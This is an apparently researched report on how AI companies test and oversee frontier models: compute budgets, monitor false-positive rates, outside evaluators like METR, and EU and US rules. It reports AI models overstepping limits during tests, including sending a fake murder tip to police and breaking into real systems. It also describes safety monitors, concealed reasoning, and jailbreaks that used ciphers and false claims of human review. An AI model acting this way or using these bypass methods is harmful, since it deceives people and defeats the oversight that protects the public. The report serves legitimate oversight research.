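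According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, during an internal review, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. Checking each day's transcripts might have shortened the delay by more than two months, much more than telling the police on the day of the discovery would have.

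Anthropic's staff may have missed the problem because they were not looking for this kind of mistake in a routine process run by a small, older model, rather than because there were too few readers. After the discovery, the company shut down the process, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off internet access in all its internal testing.

Anthropic had been slow to read its results before. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests as early as April 2026, but Anthropic only began reviewing the transcripts about three months later, on July 23. It found suspicious ones and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day.

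People could not have done the full review by hand. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 items from cybersecurity evaluations. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person about 13 working years. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At the same speed, reading those would take one person almost 45,000 working years.

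Software has to read the transcripts first, but people still have to check what it flags. Suppose 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains a real problem, and an AI monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. Out of a million transcripts, it would flag 90 with real problems and about 10,000 harmless ones. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take around 1,700 hours, nearly a year's work for one person. A company without the staff to do this will probably make the monitor less sensitive, and will then miss more of the real problems.

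Skipping the check also causes false positives. In one AISI test for research sabotage, an AI judge flagged some cases, but staff reviewed them by hand and concluded that the judge was wrong and that no model had spontaneously sabotaged anything.

### What AI agents can take over

AI can make detection much faster if the company knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would have been well suited to catching the break-ins, but it probably would not have stopped the false murder tip, because Claude was supposed to be online and nobody had forbidden it to fill in forms.

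Agents can also repair some of the faults that tests reveal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying hidden instructions. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen.

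Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

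The agents still depended on people to decide what to measure. For each fault, they worked on three to five tests that the researchers had validated beforehand. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Cheap agents therefore make it easy for builders to raise a score, so a company that uses them will need more new tests that the builders have not seen.

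Testers may have to make judgments that have no score to improve, such as which danger to investigate next or whether a proposed study would change anyone's mind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a similar skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

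Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. It scored 69% on a separate set of pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. The benchmark also treats the researchers' opinion as correct, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points. Choosing a research proposal is also not exactly the same as interpreting an evaluation. Still, a company would take a large risk by replacing its senior testers with models based on results like these.

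Good human judgement also took time. The researchers agreed with their peers only 53% of the time before talking to one another. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident answers. A company that automates its test runs but leaves one person to interpret the results will lose much of this benefit.

### Protecting a testing budget

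A company can protect its testers' resources by giving them a fixed share of its computing power, reserving machines for them, or having someone outside the product line approve their requests.

A promise of a fixed share of computing power is hard to enforce unless the company defines it precisely. OpenAI pledged a percentage but did not specify a yearly schedule, a method of counting or a person who could demand delivery. A better rule would give the testers, for example, 5% of the computing power the company uses each quarter, so that their budget grows along with the models. The company would publish the figure at the end of each quarter.

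Even a well-defined share of computing power suits testing poorly, because the work comes in bursts. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power a week and releases a model every eight weeks. Its testers need 2 units in an ordinary week and 20 in the week before a release, or 34 over the whole cycle. A 5% share gives them 40 units over the cycle, which is more than they need in total, but only 5 in the week before the release.

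Reserved machines solve this if the testers can claim all 20 units when they need them. Unused chip hours can't be saved for later, so the testers need the right to interrupt other jobs. The builders can use the machines in quiet weeks if they accept losing them at short notice. But the testers may need the machines just before a launch, when the builders want every chip and executives will be tempted to make an exception.

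So it matters who rules on exceptions. At OpenAI, Superalignment's requests went to executives who also had to supply chips to the rest of the company. A chief risk officer or a board committee has less reason to refuse. The Columbia investigators similarly recommended that NASA fund its technical authority from headquarters. But a risk officer or committee may not know whether a request is excessive, and can't hand over chips that the company has already promised to a training run.

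| Arrangement | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Grows with the company and is easy to check | Too small in release weeks; vague definitions make it worthless |
| Reserved machines | Covers sudden demand before a launch | Builders come to rely on the machines and resist giving them back |
| Approval outside the product line | Removes the conflict of interest | The approver may lack technical knowledge or spare chips |

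For release testing, it seems best to reserve machines and have someone outside the product reporting line decide on exceptions. A fixed share of compute suits longer research, where demand is steadier.

The budget also has to cover people to read the transcripts. The 30,000 trials in the earlier calculation cost $300,000 in computing. If people spent ten minutes on each transcript, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the reading would cost $750,000. A monitor that picked out 1% of the transcripts would cut this to $7,500, but the company would then depend on the monitor to pick the transcripts that matter.

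A company can also give the product lead a reason to want the testers to have enough chips. It could delay a launch until the testers report that scores have stopped rising with extra computation, or until the chief executive accepts in writing that they haven't. Holding back chips would then delay the launch.

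## Outside evaluators and the right to publish

Even a company that gives its testers enough chips and staff still decides what the results mean, and the public usually hears about the results from the company. Outside evaluators can catch mistakes that insiders miss. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a survey of its own staff, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

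Outsiders may also know things the company doesn't. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Government testers can ask colleagues in the security services how real attackers work.

Executives also have more reason to act on a bad evaluation result if outsiders can publish it. An executive who explains away a bad result normally has to persuade only colleagues, who also want the launch. Explaining it away is harder when an outside evaluator will describe the same result to customers, investors and politicians.

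Outside evaluators' influence depends on who selects them, who pays them, what they may see and what they may publish. A company that controls one of these can make the others ineffective. For example, full access and the right to publish achieve little if the company has picked an evaluator it knows to be lenient.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how auditors should be chosen and paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that could pollute heavily must send the state regulator a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years.

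The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, a lottery matched each plant with an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers did back-checks, repeating about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, so they knew what an honest audit would have found.

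Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did.

A clean audit under those rules gave the regulator almost no information about whether a plant was breaking the limit. Out of 100 plants, auditors would pass 93, and at least 52 of those 93 (56%) would be breaking the limit, compared with 59% of all plants.

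The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. If false passes for particulates fell by that much, from 52 to about 10, only about one in five clean audits would be wrong. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

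Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules but kept skewing their readings at the others. The regulator got better reports by changing the rules, without having to find better firms.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the plants under the new rules got all the changes together. With random assignment but no back-checks, for example, auditors might have been independent but saved money by not visiting the plants.

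### How far the result carries over to AI

An AI company that hires its own evaluator is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old rules. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced in September 2026, is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture could therefore lose a client and damage its relations with an important supplier if it wrote a damning report.

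Anthropic conceded the point about money in the same announcement. It would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard.

METR comes closer to independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them, and a company that disliked METR's findings could end that access.

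Three differences limit what AI companies and governments can copy from Gujarat. The first is that back-checks would work for an AI evaluator's test scores but not for judgements about risk. A second team can re-run a hacking test, just as an engineer can put a probe in a chimney to settle whether an auditor lied. If the team re-ran a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, it would have a 67% chance of catching an evaluator who had falsified five of them. But no measurement can settle whether the risk of catastrophe from a model is "low" or "very low", and two honest evaluators may disagree about it.

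Assigning evaluators by lottery also requires enough qualified candidates. Gujarat had many audit firms and hundreds of plants, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them are customers of the companies they would examine. A government or an industry fund could still choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, so that at least the company would not choose its own.

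The largest difference is who receives an honest report. In Gujarat it went to a regulator who could fine or close the plant, which is probably why the worst polluters cleaned up most. An honest report on an AI model goes to the company and perhaps to the public. The experiment is therefore good evidence that different terms would make AI evaluators more candid, but much weaker evidence that companies would then behave better.

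### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims repeatedly since 2025, and the terms have changed each time.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would, on their own, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company released an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report.

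METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case rather than building a separate one. METR saw the full report, the internal review, samples from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

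An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had fixed many of the others. METR agreed that the risk was low, but its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might reason towards a harmful goal without writing the reasoning down, and Anthropic's tests might miss it.

The redactions in 2025 were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. METR judged them reasonable because the missing passages covered information competitors could use, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about the difference in scale between Opus 4 and its predecessor. Readers of the public report can now see that METR saw an estimate of this difference, though not the estimate itself. A summary like this is easy to add and makes a redaction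 less harmful, because readers at least know that an outsider has checked the number.

The review improved the report but came five months after the release of Opus 4, so it couldn't influence the launch.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, with an appendix on the differences. An evaluator who reviews only the final version in public leaves no record of the mistakes the company corrected under pressure.

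#### The May 2026 review

METR's next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer show that it was safely below the threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. The company used their answers to argue that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

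METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably. The sample size alone is a serious limit, because as many as 17% of Anthropic's staff might have answered "yes" even if all 16 people surveyed had been picked at random and had answered "no".

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered whether the model could replace researchers, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced any of them.

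METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field since its release. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. This matters because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method will tend to use that method again, perhaps on a model whose risk is not very low.

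Anthropic agreed to revise the section. METR again published two reviews, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes, and advised readers to rely on the first. Anthropic's next report, in August, estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the question METR had said Anthropic overlooked. METR's criticism may have prompted the estimate, although models had improved so much by August that Anthropic might have addressed the question anyway.

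#### The reviews of autumn 2026

METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment on October 20 and the section on automated research on November 5. That day it also published its own assessment of Anthropic's pace of research. METR was now using the company's internal data to make its own case, as well as checking the one Anthropic had written.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

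METR could judge this partly because it had read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private one, its best estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

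The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic had left out how close the figure was to 2 and how unsure it was, and METR, quoted by KSL, found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Only an outsider who had seen both versions could have pointed this out. It is the clearest case so far of an outside evaluator correcting what a company had told the public.

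In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators report that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They published a table showing which important evidence they could and could not discuss.

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

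His second reason is a good one, and it would apply even to a company with no interest in profit. But the redactions are a problem here because METR and Anthropic both found much of the hidden evidence open to several interpretations, and other researchers might have found a better one. In 2025 Anthropic redacted little, and METR thought the redactions were reasonable. A year later METR saw far more, but a much larger share of what mattered to its conclusions stayed secret. An evaluator with deeper access sees more trade secrets, so readers can check less of METR's evidence and have to rely more on its judgement.

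### A report on four companies

METR tried a different arrangement in early 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is unusually open about how this process worked.

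The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier contracts, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The companies did have other kinds of control. Before approving the use of its confidential information, any company could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

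A silent exit can distort a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose eight companies join, the evaluator finds serious problems at four, and three of those four leave. The published report then covers five companies, one of which has a serious problem. Readers would think 20% of the companies had one, when 50% did. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but under these terms readers would not have known if one had. Announcing the participants at the start would let readers see who left, although some companies might then refuse to join.

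METR also held back voluntarily. It depends on good relations with the companies, and acknowledged that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question.

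Any careful author might drop a weak claim like that, but METR would presumably have been less likely to drop one that flattered a company, so the report is probably slightly biased in the companies' favour. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about the bias only because METR described it, which a more compromised evaluator would be less likely to do.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

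On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

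Most of these exceptions are easy to defend, but the one for architecture could matter. Companies often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, and a change in architecture could let a model do more reasoning without writing it out. METR's main objection in 2025 was about this kind of unwritten reasoning.

Anthropic is building three tiers of outside evaluation:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Who is in it |
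|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Anything, subject to limited redactions that they may publicly dispute | Nobody named |
| Third | Nearly as much as an employee | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

In the third tier, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

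This last right gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. If Anthropic removes an embarrassing fact on a weak pretext, METR can say so publicly, and readers may imagine something worse. The right is less useful if METR hesitates to use it, as it did in the four-company pilot.

Anthropic says its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture's Faculty, are at an early stage and have more limited access and publication rights. So the evaluator it pays currently has less freedom to publish than the unpaid one. Anthropic says it starts new evaluators on tighter terms because they first have to learn how its models work. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

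Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison shows that the scheme has too few people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

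Six people can't review every safety decision at a large AI company, but they can learn a good deal from a sample that the company can't predict. Suppose Anthropic makes 10,000 safety decisions in a year and METR examines 100 at random. If 5% of the decisions are seriously flawed, METR has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only five of the 10,000 are flawed, it has a 95% chance of finding none. A small team can therefore detect widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single disastrous decision unless an employee points it out, so freedom to talk to staff is at least as valuable as access to files.

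The comparison with banks also fails for a reason that more staff would not change. Bank examiners have legal powers and stay even if the bank dislikes their findings, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### The dispute over publication

A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (carried in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). In September, Amodei had called for evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

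Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic replied that it did not fit all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

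The difference between approving a text and redacting confidential facts depends on who defines "confidential". Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies use such clauses routinely, but a clause like this can work as a veto if the company decides what counts as confidential and the evidence that a model is dangerous comes from the company's internal data. Anthropic's narrow categories, fixed in advance, are a clear improvement.

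The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but every outsider with deep access is another target for thieves.

But some of the proposed remedies would damage the evaluation. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, and an engineer who wants to tell an evaluator about an ignored result probably won't with a colleague listening. The parties also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who works at only one company depends more on that company and can't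 compare it with its rivals.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has promised an approach similar to Anthropic's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI wants companies and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing starts and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would control their findings, and companies could protect sensitive information.

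The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how such terms can work. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved, but they found gaps in the data and spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If the investigators had kept to the agreed scope, they would have based their report on incomplete records without being able to say what was missing.

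OpenAI redacted non-public information from the two organisations' report. The organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redactions.

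This pressure would remain even if OpenAI gave up every right over the text, because evaluators who wonder whether the company will invite them back may soften their own reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

#### Standards and the power to choose

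Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations that includes METR, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for outside tests. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

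Common terms help if most good evaluators hold to them, because a company then can't go elsewhere for a more obedient one. They help less if a large consulting firm will accept weaker terms. The terms also have to describe access precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying it. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, since outsiders are often short of all three. An evaluator with the model's weights but only two days to study them has excellent access to the model but too little time to test it.

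Common terms don't determine who chooses the evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose instead. It can already request outside reviews of risk reports, though Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not used this power for the August report. Without a new law or more money, the trust could appoint METR for a fixed term of several years, which would prevent Anthropic's executives from ending the arrangement after a bad review.

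### Government institutes

Government testers don't need money or contracts from the companies they test. The UK founded AISI in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. The US soon founded an institute of the same name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both test some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers.

In one early joint exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked. Each institute ran its own tests. The American testers tried a series of publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and most of them worked. The testers noted that other models had similar weaknesses.

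Anthropic released the model on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their technical report on November 19, so people were using the model for four weeks before they could read what the government's testers had found. The delay had some justification, since a detailed account of working attacks also helps attackers. But it meant the report could influence the release only through Anthropic.

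Developers have often quickly fixed specific faults that institutes reported to them privately. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer systems it was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response.

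Anthropic reported similar results the same month. The two institutes had got past its classifiers by hiding harmful requests in ciphers and by inserting false claims that a human had already reviewed the content. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic patched the individual faults, but the universal jailbreak led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

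These are some of the best-documented cases of outside tests changing what a company did. In each, the fault was specific enough to repair, and the company could repair it without delaying or giving up a launch. Developers have good reason to welcome findings like that, since they would otherwise learn of the flaw from an attacker. The cases provide little evidence of how a company would respond if an institute concluded that a model should not go on sale at all.

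Neither institute can make a developer share a model or allow more time for testing, and neither can stop a release after a bad result. Only a law could give them those powers. CAISI could test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 without permission because DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download. With closed models, the institutes have to work with the version and the time that the developer gives them.

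## What laws and public pledges require

The British and American institutes test models only when a developer agrees, but legislators have begun to require some testing. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws, though Congress has passed nothing comparable. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the three state laws as effectively a national standard, because they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use.

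| Rule | Who must follow it | Status in December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | In force, with fines possible since August | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
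| New York RAISE Act | Much the same group | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same group | Signed July 2026, most duties start January 2028 | Civil action by the attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Signed September 2026, registration compulsory from 2029 | Removal from the register |
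| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Voluntary | None |

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did that month, but it must then show that it complies with the Act by other means. The Code's rules on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

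The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, test it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a withdrawal yet. The experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that the AI Office had too few staff, and wanted 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall.

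### Separation

Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for a model's risks into four parts. Regulators will presume that a company has done this properly if it assigns them as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run research or product development, since their work creates the risk.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes assessing the risks, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also run research or product development.
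- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. A company can choose a different structure, but it then loses the presumption and may have to defend its choice. For example, Anthropic's 2024 decision to make its chief science officer responsible for its scaling policy would not fit the third part.

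Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded provided for no executive risk officer, a gap the Code aims to fill. The Code places the risk officer among the company's top executives, which makes it harder to give the job to someone junior. But it doesn't give the officer a veto or regulate the officer's pay, which Ellul and Yerramilli included in their measure of a bank risk officer's standing.

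Companies must also bring in outside evaluators, with two exemptions. The Code defines these evaluators as people who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and who reach their conclusions free from its control.

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed, or had on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher than the old one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This spares small models a full outside evaluation. But the wording seems to let a company use an exempted model as the reference for the next one. If ten models in a row each scored 2% higher than the last, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original, and no outsider would have tested any of the ten. The company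 would have to argue each time that the increase was immaterial, and the AI Office could disagree.

The second exemption applies if the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, companies could use this exemption often.

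Illinois has the strictest rule on outside audits in the United States. From 2028, large developers must hire independent third parties to audit every year whether the developers follow their own published safety frameworks, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. But unlike most AI evaluations, these audits go to the state, which can act on them.

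California has instead regulated the auditors. Under AB 1405, auditors may not assess their own earlier work, have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the client in the past 12 months. SB 813 lets the state designate better-qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", using criteria it must publish by May 2027. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that neither law requires developers to have an audit. The main incentive is that a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm from a model.

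### Authority

Under the Code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. These requirements are firmer than the "may consider" wording of most companies' own policies.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for mistakes such as under-elicitation. It must do this for four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave cyberattacks out of its framework, as Anthropic did in the February 2026 version of its own policy. But the AI Office doesn't approve the tiers before a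 release, so in practice the company's executives still sign off.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before it took effect, a company that broke its own policy in the state mainly risked its reputation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and did not prevent the withdrawal. A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document, where breaking them carries less legal risk.

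The Illinois law requires developers to explain how they review test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The explicit coverage of internal use is valuable, but the law leaves the decision with the company. None of the three states gives an official the power to approve or refuse a launch.

### Resources

The Code is unusually specific about what testers need. It requires boards and senior executives to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone responsible for managing the risks. Its appendix on model evaluations adds more detail.

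Testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are studying, as indicated by a PhD or equivalent research record, experience designing a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. They must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineers to check the results for software bugs or refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is.

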